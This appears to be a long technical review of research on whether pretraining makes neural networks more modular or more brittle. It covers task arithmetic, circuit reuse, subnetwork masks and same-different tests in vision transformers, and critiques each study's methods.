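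They also argue that pretraining may lead a language model to develop a separate, makeshift version of arithmetic for calculus. The model meets both subjects at the same time, so it needs some arithmetic to predict text about calculus before it can add reliably. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The small transformer in *Assign and Add* did better than we would expect from this argument, since it ended up with one adder for both kinds of sum.

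Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things, but in all three tries it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed with a list of words. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. They infer that the models have separate mechanisms for what should be one skill.

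That inference is weaker than it looks, because a model with a single adder would make the same mistake if it failed to pass the right numbers to the adder when the objects were animals. The *Assign and Add* transformer had this kind of fault partway through training. Wrong answers in one context show that a skill does not carry over to it, but they don't show which part of the network is responsible.

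Studies that look inside networks are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite a transformer trained on Othello moves that tracked the board using many local rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and pieces were already on B4 and C4. Other researchers found language models doing arithmetic with rules that each worked for a limited range of numbers. These findings look like fracture, but the Othello model was trained only on Othello, and none of these studies compared networks that started pretrained with networks that started untrained.

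GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues accept that it may have merged its ways of adding, but note that it may only have covered more cases, as the trained skull covers every pixel. This caution is reasonable, but it means that correct answers can never count against the hypothesis, so testing it requires looking inside the models.

### When gradient descent finds order

Later work suggests that gradient descent can find better-organized solutions, at least in small networks. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained networks to draw the same skull, butterfly and apple. They looked for pairs of units in the same layer with similar patterns, removed one unit from each pair and continued training the network. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units became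 visibly more symmetrical. Three standard ways of shrinking a network to a similar size did not have this effect, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number.

The method also depended on network depth. For the skull, it worked with 12 layers but failed with 11 or 13, and the best depth differed for other pictures. No setting recovered the full organization of the evolved networks.

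Do and colleagues also scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and having a vision-language model judge the pictures. Standard methods scored 0, and theirs scored between 0.05 and 0.28. These scores are hard to interpret because the main text and the appendix give nearly opposite criteria. According to the main text, a weight counts if the altered picture still shows the same object, but the question in the appendix's prompt is whether the content has meaningfully changed. The drawings of the units are more convincing than these scores.

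Do and colleagues explain the narrow range by arguing that many settings of the weights draw the same picture, and that the organized ones become a tiny share of the total as a network gets wider or deeper than it needs to be. This would make organized solutions rare in large models, which are very wide, but it would apply equally to a pretrained network and an untrained one of the same size. The theory also has a gap. Do and colleagues argue that at the ideal size there is essentially only one solution, and that it is organized, yet their own figures put the organized share at that size at about 0.26% for a task with three parts.

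Kumar and colleagues had asked whether a network trained on many skulls would eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical. Do and colleagues trained one network on the skull, the butterfly and the apple together and found no organized units. This suggests that variety may not help, but three unrelated pictures are very different from a large collection of skulls.

Changing what training rewards may work better. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress the first network's activity, and rewarded the first for making its activity easy to compress. The first network still drew the butterfly, but its units had more regular patterns. This result suggests that such order doesn't require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, though Kumar and colleagues had suggested it might. The same method helped a small transformer learn division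 in a number system that wraps around at 97. The transformer generalized to new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone.

Lehman and Stanley tested whether poor organization hurts a network when it learns something new. One task was to output a number's absolute value, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. They built some networks by hand so that the same mechanism handled both positive and negative numbers, and trained others from scratch. They then fine-tuned all of them on positive numbers only, first towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original. After many rounds, the hand-built networks had forgotten much less about negative numbers than the trained ones. Evolved picture networks also forgot less than networks trained to draw the same pictures. The advantage disappeared when the new task did not fit the network's organization, or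 when the change was too large.

This matters for pretrained networks because fine-tuning often uses data from a narrow part of what they have learned. But the test detects entanglement more than fracture. If a network had completely separate halves for positive and negative numbers, fine-tuning on positive numbers would not change the negative half, so the network would forget nothing. However, because the network is fractured, it would fail to apply a new slope to both sides.

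### Ten dimensions or 242

Next-symbol prediction, the task used to pretrain language models, may itself encourage separate codes. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using small transformers and artificial data. At each step, five hidden processes each produced a symbol, and a fixed table turned each combination of five symbols into a single number from 0 to 431. The transformer saw only these numbers.

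To predict the next number well, the transformer has to keep track of the state of each process. What it knows about one process takes three values, but they have to add up to a fixed total, so only two can vary freely. It could store this knowledge in two ways:

- A joint code, with a value for every combination of states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.
- A factored code, with a separate space for each process, needs 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions.

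After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activity, whereas a joint code would have needed 135. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but models with 480 gave similar results. The processes also occupied nearly separate spaces, which totaled 14 dimensions when counted one at a time and 12 when counted together. The transformers still learned a factored code when some processes influenced others, provided that each number could be used to update the estimate for each process separately.

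Shai and colleagues then broke that condition by replacing some of the numbers with random ones. If the part of a number that belongs to one process looks plausible, the number is probably genuine, which makes it better evidence about the other four. A factored code loses this information. The transformers still reached a code of about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% random numbers, they stayed close to 10 dimensions and lost some accuracy. With more noise, they slowly expanded into a higher-dimensional code. Older recurrent networks had a weaker preference for factoring, which became less clear as the networks got larger.

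Shai and colleagues see this as a reason for the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. They expect the pressure to be even greater in large models, because a joint code for everything in the training data could never fit. That may be true, but they tested only small transformers on processes they had designed to be separable.

The two groups also measured different things. Shai and colleagues showed where a network stores information, while the skull experiment is about whether one mechanism does the same job everywhere. A network could keep five processes in separate spaces and still use different mechanisms for the same job. Later layers can also overwrite a factored code, as in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*.

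### A word and its category

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked for separate codes in language models trained on real text. Many English words, such as "walk", can be a noun or a verb. If a model represents the word and its category separately, going from noun to verb should shift the code for "walk" in the same way as the code for any other word. They averaged each model's activity over many uses of a word in each category and split the result into parts:

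code(word, category) = overall average + word part + category part + remainder.

This has the same form as the pricing formula for coloured shapes, and the remainder again belongs to one particular pair. Suppose, for example, that the code is a single number: 1 for "walk" as a noun, 3 for "walk" as a verb, 2 for "run" as a noun and 6 for "run" as a verb. Becoming a verb adds 2 to "walk" but 4 to "run", so no fixed category part can reproduce all four values. The best split leaves a remainder of 0.5 or −0.5 for each pair, and the squares of these remainders add up to about 7% of the total squared difference from the average.

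In all six models, the word and category parts were almost completely separate. Removing the category direction left more than 99% of the word part intact. But there was also a remainder, which grew from layer to layer and overlapped with both parts. In the two largest models, a simple classifier given only the remainder could tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses at least 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models had a general code for the category and also stored some of the same information word by word.

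Three of the models, called BabyLM, trained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The other three, called Pythia, trained on about 300 billion. The remainder in the final layer, as a share of the three parts, was larger in the models that had trained on more text:

| Category | BabyLM, 3 billion tokens | Pythia, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 10–13% | 24–25% |
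| Subject or object | 5–7% | 9% |

Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that pretraining makes networks less modular. But besides the amount of text, the two groups also differ in their designs and in how they divide text into tokens. The BabyLM models went through a small collection of child-appropriate text 20 times, while Pythia trained on a much broader collection. Any of these differences could affect the remainder.

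A larger remainder isn't necessarily a fault, either. A "run" in a stocking has little to do with running, and a model trained on more text will have learned more such cases. That could also explain why the remainder is smaller for subjects and objects, since a noun usually means the same thing in both roles.

Some of the remainder may have nothing to do with the text. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on artificial languages, including some in which word and category had strictly separate effects. They still detected a remainder in 45% of the runs on those languages, against the 5% expected by chance, although it was typically only about half a percent in the widest networks. They did not test the language models under a distribution shift, so it's unknown whether a larger remainder makes a model more brittle.

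## Looking for separate subnetworks with and without pretraining

A fairer test than the word-and-category comparison is to train the same architecture on the same task with and without pretraining. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Break It Down*, using tasks that combine two rules. They tested whether a network learns each rule as a separate part or learns only the conjunction. If the case against pretraining is right, a pretrained network should learn only the conjunction.

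### Two rules in one task

In each example, the network is given four pictures and has to pick the one that breaks a rule. In one version, every picture contains two shapes, and the rule is that one must be inside the other and touching it. The odd picture can break either half of the rule or both. Other versions combine one of these halves with a rule about the number of shapes.

The language tasks use sets of four sentences. Three have a singular subject and a singular verb, like "the farmer near the parents is old". In the fourth, the subject or the verb is plural, as in "the farmers near the parents is old". Lepori and colleagues left out sentences in which both are plural, because those are grammatical. A pretrained network probably recognizes grammatical sentences already, and would have to unlearn this to pick one out as different. A corresponding task uses plural sentences, and two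 more tasks replace the verb with a pronoun such as "himself" or "themselves".

A network could solve any of these tasks without separating the rules, by learning what a correct picture looks like as a whole and rejecting everything else. To test whether the networks separated the rules, Lepori and colleagues froze each trained network and learned a mask on a simpler task in which only one rule mattered. They tested the resulting subnetwork on examples where the odd picture broke only that rule, and on examples where it broke only the other rule. Then they removed the subnetwork and ran both tests on the rest of the network.

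Suppose the subnetwork for "inside" scores 95% on the inside rule and 35% on the contact rule, where guessing would give 25%. With that subnetwork removed, the rest of the network scores 30% on the inside rule and 85% on the contact rule. In this made-up example, the subnetwork does 60 points better on the inside rule and the rest of the network does 55 points better on the contact rule, as we would expect from separate parts. If the network had learned only the conjunction, both differences would be close to zero.

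### Why the removal test matters

Finding a subnetwork that follows only one rule is weak evidence that the network learned a modular solution. Lepori and colleagues ran the same mask search on networks with random weights and found such subnetworks there too, so the search can create one just by choosing which random weights to keep.

However, removing those subnetworks from ResNet50, a standard image network, reduced accuracy to chance on both rules. In BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, the rest of the random network often did better on the rule whose subnetwork was removed, the opposite of what would happen in a modular network.

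Among networks trained from scratch, ResNet50 passed the removal test in three of six cases (two rules in each of three tasks), meaning that it differed significantly from the random networks. It passed for neither rule in the inside-and-contact task. In the number-and-contact task, it seemed to have a compact part for contact but to spread number more widely. BERT-Small passed for all four kinds of language rule, but random versions of it often showed the reverse pattern, which made them a weak baseline. Removing the verb subnetwork produced a difference that was not significantly above or below zero.

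The masks also suggest some separation. In one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number", three searches for the "inside" subnetwork chose nearly the same weights, with at least 96% overlap in every layer. The weights common to all the "inside" masks overlapped with those common to all the "number" masks by at most 12% before the final two layers, and by about 24% and 32% in those two.

However, the procedure favoured modular-looking results. For each rule, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings of the mask search and, among those that gave an accurate subnetwork, kept the one with the largest difference in the expected direction after removing the subnetwork. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of searching again, which gave the trained networks an advantage. This advantage should matter less when comparing pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, because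 both went through the full search.

### The two starts compared

On language tasks, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Small models pretrained on general text. On all four tasks, removing a subnetwork separated the two rules more consistently in these models than in those trained from scratch. Repeated mask searches also gave more similar results in the pretrained models. For ResNet50, they saw no clear difference between pretrained networks and those trained from scratch.

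They plotted these differences but did not test whether the gap between the two starts was statistically significant, and they had only three networks for each task and start. The mask sizes listed in their appendix give another way to compare the starts:

| Tasks | Weights in the median mask, from scratch | Weights in the median mask, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | 559,000 | 54,000 |
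| ResNet50, all three picture tasks | 1.7 million | 0.8 million |

The pretrained language networks could follow a single rule with about a tenth as many weights as those without pretraining. But a smaller subnetwork isn't necessarily more separate. In ResNet50, masks were also about half as large after pretraining, with no clear gain in modularity. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because some masks covered the whole network and others only its later layers.

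The comparison is also unfair for one of the four language tasks, sentences with singular pronouns, because two of the three pretrained networks did not learn it. They reached only 65.5% and 63.5% accuracy, while all three networks trained from scratch reached 100%. The result for that task therefore depends on a single pretrained network.

The lack of benefit in ResNet50 is weak evidence about pretraining as people usually practise it. Lepori and colleagues used SimCLR, a method that makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both versions similar codes. The pictures came from the training sets of the three tasks, with no photographs and no large general dataset, so the network had no new variety to learn separate parts from. The language and picture results also come from different architectures and kinds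 of pretraining, so the contrast between them can't show that pretraining helps with language but not with vision.

The language result is still some evidence against the argument that pretraining leaves networks with fixed conjunctions. In ordinary English, singular subjects nearly always go with singular verbs. A pretrained network could have solved the odd-one-out task with one feature for whether a sentence is grammatical, because only the odd sentence was ungrammatical. That feature would have combined subject number and verb number, but the removal test suggests that the networks kept them at least partly separate.

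This is not evidence that they were less brittle, because Lepori and colleagues did not test the networks on new combinations or under a distribution shift. They also leave open how modularity relates to compositional generalization. In their sentences, the subject was always the second word, so a part that seems to detect whether the subject is singular or plural may only check the second word. Such a part would be separate from the rest of the network but would still fail on a sentence with the subject elsewhere.

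The experiment is also a narrow test of modularity. The researchers chose the rules in advance, so they could not discover a network that divided the work differently. They trained without dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, because dropout makes networks less sensitive to the removal of parts. The tasks also test only for specialization, not for reuse.

### Specialized groups during pretraining

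Larger language models also develop specialized parts as they pretrain. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied two of these models, Switch Transformer and T5, in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*. Switch Transformer has layers with built-in groups of units, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only one expert per layer. T5 has no built-in groups, so the researchers grouped its units using correlations between them.

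They measured how well each unit's activity predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no questions. Most of these were about which of two meanings a word had, and the rest covered facts and standard language tasks. For each question, they picked the best 1% of units in a layer. They called a group specialized in an area, such as facts, if it contained far more of these units than chance would put there. In T5, the share of specialized groups was:

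| Weights | How units were grouped | Word meanings | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | At random | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pretrained | At random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Pretrained | By correlation | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

Even random groups of pretrained units often looked specialized in word meanings, partly because the same units did well on many questions while the statistical test treated the questions as independent. The difference between the two pretrained rows is better evidence for modules, and it is largest in relative terms for language tasks. The table has no row for untrained units grouped by correlation, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of the grouping.

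When Zhang and colleagues added noise to about 3% of T5's groups, chosen for their importance to language tasks, accuracy on such tasks fell to the level of guessing. Adding noise to the same number of individually chosen units did less damage. This shows that the groups matter, but they are modular only if other abilities survive the noise, and the experiment measured only language tasks. In Switch Transformer, the groups seemed easier to replace. After fine-tuning, the model averaged 74.45 on seven tasks when restricted to specialized groups in its last four layers, and 72.78 when restricted to the others.

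Zhang and colleagues also pretrained both models themselves and examined copies saved during training. The ranking of groups by how well they predicted the answers was largely stable after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual units took about 75%. Averaging over many units would make a group's score steadier, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because random groups settled more slowly than the real ones. They conclude that pretraining first builds a rough modular structure and then refines the units within it. This conclusion is less secure for T5, because they had defined its groups using the finished model.

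These results show that pretraining creates specialization that random weights lack. The comparison was with untrained networks, so the results don't show whether pretraining creates more specialization than training from scratch on a task does.

### Circuits that become less consistent

A study of a later model seems to point the other way. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMo-2-1B, a language model that pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens. They divided it into 272 components, each an attention head (a part of an attention layer) or a whole block of ordinary units. For each example of a task, they estimated how much each component affected the answer and called the top 10% that example's circuit. They then measured how much the circuits had in common:

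Reuse@P = average over examples of (number of shared components in the example's circuit ÷ size of the circuit),

where a component counts as shared if it appears in at least P% of the circuits for that task. If circuits have 27 components and an average of 18 are shared at the 95% threshold, Reuse@95 is 18/27, or about 67%.

Reuse@95 was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then fell, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, and stayed between 0% and 26% for the rest of the main training stage. This fall may not be the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe, because for most of this stage the model did little better than chance at addition, science questions and questions about the colours of objects. The early circuits for those tasks can't have been mechanisms for solving them. They may have consisted of components that the model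 needed for any text.

Li and Subramani also measured whether the shared components mattered for the task:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set of components − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ original accuracy.

The random set has the same size and mix of components as the circuit. This measure means little when the original accuracy is near chance. The clearest case was the task of naming the person who receives something. With larger circuits, containing up to 30% of the components, necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage of training, then fell to 9–13% after a final phase of training on selected text.

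Neither measure shows whether a circuit is separate from those for other tasks. For that, Li and Subramani define a specificity gap: the drop in accuracy on a task when they remove its own circuit, minus the average drop when they remove other tasks' circuits. They did not track this gap through pretraining, but they did measure it in five other finished models. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, they got these results:

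| What the circuits consist of | Median Reuse@50 | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual units | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The models look almost completely entangled at the level of heads and blocks, where removing another task's circuit does as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual units are much more specific to their task, but examples of the same task share few units. A fall in Reuse@95 during pretraining therefore doesn't show that modularity fell, because a model could become less consistent across examples while its tasks became easier to separate.

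### Adding and subtracting skills

Researchers can also look for separation using task arithmetic. They fine-tune copies of one pretrained network on different tasks, compute how each copy's weights changed, and add all the changes to the original network. If the changes don't interfere, the combined network should do each task about as well as the copy fine-tuned on it.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the property that makes it work, which they call weight disentanglement. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and τ₁, τ₂ and so on the changes from fine-tuning on each task. Each change has a multiplier α that sets how much of it to add. The network is weight disentangled if its output for an input x is

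f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + … + g₀(x).

Each numbered function g belongs to one task and is zero for inputs from any other task. The last one, g₀, covers inputs that belong to none of the tasks. Suppose task 1 is to recognize cars and task 2 is to read digits. For a picture of a car, every function except g₁ is zero, so adding the changes for digits doesn't affect the answer.

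Real networks only come close to this. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two tasks and measure the share of each task's inputs on which adding the other task's change alters the answer. The error is the sum of the two shares. If the answer changes for 4% of car pictures and 6% of digits, the error is 0.10. In CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, the error was small near the pretrained weights but grew when the researchers added more than the full change for each task.

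They fine-tuned CLIP's image network on eight collections, including cars, textures, traffic signs and digits, and tuned a single multiplier for all eight changes. In his doctoral thesis, Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, gives the results of the same experiment with random starting weights. Average accuracy on the eight tasks was:

| Start | Before fine-tuning | After adding all eight changes |
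|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, smaller network | 48.4% | 71.4% |
| Pretrained, larger network | 64.4% | 85.1% |
| Random, smaller network | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Random, larger network | 5.2% | 4.8% |

The changes made to the pretrained networks still interfered with each other somewhat. On average, the combined network kept 76.5% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned copies in the smaller size and 88.8% in the larger. With random starting weights, adding the changes left accuracy at about chance.

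Favero concludes that networks acquire weight disentanglement during pretraining, but the comparison is not quite fair. The networks with random starts averaged only 48.5% on their own tasks in the smaller size and 18.0% in the larger, even before anyone combined their changes. Each also had to learn basic visual features, such as edges, from the start, and eight separately learned versions of those features could interfere with each other when added together. A pretrained network already has such features, so its changes can be smaller and more specific to the task.

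Subtracting a change works somewhat like ablation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted as much of each task's change as they could while keeping 95% of the network's accuracy at recognizing objects in photographs, which served as the control task. In the smaller network, average accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell from 48.4% to 24.0%, while control accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%.

Weight disentanglement is a weaker kind of modularity than the pricing example requires. Its definition assumes that the tasks have entirely different inputs, such as cars and digits, and requires only that changes for one task don't affect the other. A network could store every coloured shape as a separate fact and still keep those facts apart from the ones it stores about cars. That separation wouldn't help it price a red circle if red circles were missing from its training data.

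### Why the changes don't interfere

One early explanation was that fine-tuning a pretrained network is lazy, meaning that adding two changes to the weights also adds their effects on the output. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying the same changes to a straight-line approximation of the smaller network. Combined accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so ordinary fine-tuning was not lazy, and task arithmetic relied on more than the straight-line part. When they fine-tuned the approximation itself, which forces training to be lazy, combined accuracy rose to 76.5%. Lazy fine-tuning can therefore improve the separation between tasks, but it does not explain why ordinary fine-tuning also separates them.

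Even lazy changes can interfere if they affect the output on another task's inputs. Favero shows that they won't interfere if the network can represent each task using only patterns that are zero outside that task's inputs. He found signs of this in CLIP, where the patterns used to classify aerial images were much stronger on aerial images than on pictures of cars. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, and it applies to the straight-line version of the network. He doesn't explain how pretraining produces the separation.

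*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) looks for a more general cause of weight disentanglement. It proves that a single property of a network is enough to produce disentanglement and also makes the network's weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles to one another). The property is hard to enforce directly during training, so the proposed method encourages orthogonality instead, which improved the results of several kinds of task arithmetic. The proof doesn't explain why pretraining would give a network this property.

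## Judging same or different in vision transformers

The pricing example requires separate codes for the shape and colour of a single object, and task arithmetic does not test for these. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) looked for such codes in vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of square patches. It also tested the same networks on new combinations of shape and colour, so its results bear on both modularity and brittleness.

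### Comparing objects and comparing pairs

In the first task, a picture contains two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The network should answer "same" only if both the shape and the colour match. In the second task, a picture contains two pairs of objects, and the network has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs, as with two red stars and two blue crosses, or if they differ within both pairs. Children under six struggle with this kind of task.

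For each task, the networks trained on 6,400 pictures, half of them "same". One network started from random weights and the others from five kinds of pretraining:

- CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions.
- DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled pictures, by giving altered versions of a picture similar codes.
- ImageNet pretraining used 14.2 million photographs labelled by category.
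- DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, used 1.28 million pictures.
- MAE learned to fill in hidden patches, also on 1.28 million pictures.

When all 256 combinations of shape and colour could appear in training, the CLIP and DINOv2 networks scored at least 97% on new pictures in both tasks. The network trained from scratch scored 80.5% on the first task and 50.1% on the second, where guessing would give 50%.

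### First the objects, then the comparison

To see how the networks did this, Lepori and colleagues measured what share of each head's attention from an object's patches went to patches outside that object. A head that sends 10% of this attention outside is mostly gathering information about one object, while one that sends 90% outside may be comparing objects.

In the CLIP networks, heads of the first kind dominated the first half of the layers and heads of the second kind dominated the rest. In the second task, attention peaked first between the two objects of a pair and then between the pairs, which is the order in which a person might work out the answer. DINOv2 had similar but less cleanly divided stages, and ImageNet pretraining produced a loose version of them. The DINO and MAE networks mixed the two kinds of head throughout. The network trained from scratch on the first task had almost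 no heads that stayed within an object.

Attention patterns show where information can travel but not what it contains, so Lepori and colleagues swapped activations along learned axes, trying to change only an object's shape or only its colour. As in the pricing example, a swap that changes one property without changing the other is evidence of a factored code. For instance, giving a red star the colour code of a blue circle from a second picture should make the model judge it the same as a blue star beside it.

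These swaps worked well in the early layers of the CLIP and DINOv2 networks and less well in the others. Each object covered four patches, and while learning the axes the researchers shuffled which patch of one object supplied the code for which patch of the other, so a swap could succeed only if every patch held a code for the whole object. Swaps that took the code from the wrong object in the second picture failed, as expected.

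The researchers next tested whether the comparison works on codes the networks have never produced. They gave both objects the same invented colour code to make them match, or different invented codes to make them differ, and did the same for shape. Codes made by adding those of two real objects worked best, and averages of two real codes worked somewhat. Codes sampled from the range of real values had limited success, and random codes did not work. The networks had therefore learned more than a list of particular objects, but they could not compare arbitrary codes.

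In the second task, the CLIP and DINOv2 networks also had a general code for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" code to a matching pair at the right layer made the network treat the pair as mismatched, whatever its shapes and colours. This worked much less well with the other kinds of pretraining.

### Testing new combinations

Lepori and colleagues then repeated the training with only 32 of the 256 combinations, so that each shape appeared in just two colours. They tested the networks on new pictures of those 32 objects and on pictures of the remaining combinations:

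| Start | First task, training accuracy | First task, familiar combinations | First task, new combinations | Second task, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | 98.1% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 98.1% | 92.3% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 98.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| From scratch | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

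Every pretrained network did far better on new combinations than the one trained from scratch (last row). That network had not learned the task, since it reached only 77.3% on its training pictures, and its accuracy fell by just half a point on new combinations. Its low score therefore doesn't show that training from scratch makes a network brittle.

The training settings may partly explain the result. The researchers report using the same very small learning rate, 0.000001, for every initialization. Small steps suit a network that already has useful features, but a network with random weights has to change much more.

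To compare factoring with generalization across the different starting points, the researchers averaged the success rates of each network's best shape and colour swaps and plotted that average against the network's accuracy. Networks with more successful swaps were more accurate on familiar combinations, new combinations, and entirely new shapes and colours. The trend covers at most six networks, and the researchers reported no correlation coefficient.

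The two measurements also overlap. Some of the pictures used for the swaps contained combinations the network had not trained on, so a network that handles such combinations badly would also tend to fail the swaps. Swaps also cannot work reliably in a network that often misjudges ordinary pictures. Lepori and colleagues call the correlation with performance on new combinations "not extremely surprising".

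The table also gives evidence against a tight link between the stages and generalization. DINO and MAE produced no clear stages, yet both networks scored about 95% on new combinations in the first task. In the second task they did slightly better than the ImageNet network, which had loose stages. Clear stages coincided with a clear advantage only for CLIP and DINOv2, and only in the harder task.

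### Building the structure in

A more direct test is to impose the structure on a network that starts from random weights. Lepori and colleagues did this with two extra losses, penalties added to the ordinary training error. One rewarded the network for keeping shape in one half of an early layer's code and colour in the other half. The other rewarded some heads in earlier layers for attending within objects and some in later layers for attending between them. On the first task, again with 32 combinations in training, the results were:

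| Extra loss | Training accuracy | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Separates shape from colour | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Enforces the two stages | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Either loss was enough for the network to learn the task, so here the gap in accuracy between familiar and new combinations is evidence about brittleness. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points on new combinations with separate codes for shape and colour, but by only 1.6 points with enforced stages. Having separate codes in one layer did not stop the rest of the network from relying on familiar combinations, much as in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*.

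In the second task, neither loss alone improved accuracy much on new combinations. Using both raised accuracy above 90% on familiar combinations and to 77.4% on new ones, still below every pretrained network.

This is better evidence that structure helps than the correlation is, because the researchers changed the structure themselves. But the losses also gave the network information that ordinary training did not. One used the correct shape and colour of every object, and the other used the objects' locations. Some of the improvement may come from that extra information.

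### When the network trained from scratch learns the task

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, allows a fairer comparison of brittleness. The researchers tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each starting point and reported the median of five runs. They compared vision transformers with ResNet-50, the image network in *Break It Down*, using test objects that never appeared in training.

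In one experiment, the networks trained on textured, coloured shapes. The researchers then tested them on shapes without colour, and on plain grey shapes without colour or texture:

| Network and start | Coloured shapes | Colour removed | Colour and texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 92.9% | 66.2% | 62.6% |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 100% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Transformer, CLIP | 100% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
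| ResNet-50, from scratch | 82.6% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 94.4% | 90.1% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 98.1% | 96.2% | 90.8% |

Pretraining made the network much less brittle on this task. The transformer trained from scratch did learn the task, but mostly by comparing colours. When two objects had the same colour but different shapes and textures, it answered "same" 86% of the time, compared with 12% for the CLIP transformer.

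The result was the opposite for ResNet-50. The network trained from scratch lost almost no accuracy when colour and texture were removed, while the one pretrained on ImageNet lost 16 points and ended up less accurate. CLIP pretraining also led to a larger drop than training from scratch, although the final accuracy was higher. This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim that pretraining increases brittleness, but the effect depends on the architecture and the test covered only one kind of shift. The result isn't evidence about modularity, because the researchers did not look for separate parts in these networks.

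The CLIP transformer had its own shortcut. It answered "same" 89% of the time when two objects shared colour and texture but not shape. The training pictures allowed this shortcut because "different" objects always differed in all three properties. After training on plain grey shapes instead, the same kind of network made this mistake only 2% of the time.

The choice of fine-tuning data mattered even more when Tartaglini and colleagues tested networks on types of object they had not been fine-tuned on. A CLIP transformer fine-tuned on black-and-white squiggles averaged 97.8% accuracy on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. The same transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes scored 100% on new coloured shapes but 50.0% on squiggles, no better than guessing. Both versions had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone did not determine whether the network was robust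 or brittle.

Pretraining may have taught the network to treat mirror images as the same. Tartaglini and colleagues took the CLIP transformer fine-tuned on squiggles and tested it on handwritten characters, using mirror images as the "different" pairs. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6% because the network called nearly every pair "same". Pretraining often includes flipped copies of pictures, which teaches a network to ignore the direction an object faces. The researchers suspect this is the cause, but they did not pretrain a network without flips to check.

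### Separate stages, failed transfer

The later study also includes a network, DINOv2, that was modular in some ways but still brittle. Lepori and colleagues took the networks trained on all 256 combinations and tested them, with no further training, on realistic computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. The lighting and backgrounds varied, and the two objects could be rotated differently or partly hidden. The CLIP network scored 93.9%. DINOv2 fell to 48.0%, from 99.5% on ordinary test pictures, and all the other networks scored about 50%.

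On the realistic pictures, DINOv2 still attended first within objects and then between them, though these stages matched CLIP's less closely. Its answers, however, were no better than chance. It may have compared the wrong properties, or required too close a match to call an object the same from different angles. In either case, separate stages and a factored code did not make it robust to the shift to realistic pictures.

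### Which pretraining separates properties

Lepori and colleagues suspect that the stages come from the amount of pretraining data, because CLIP and DINOv2 used by far the most pictures. But the five kinds of pretraining also differ in content and training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount.

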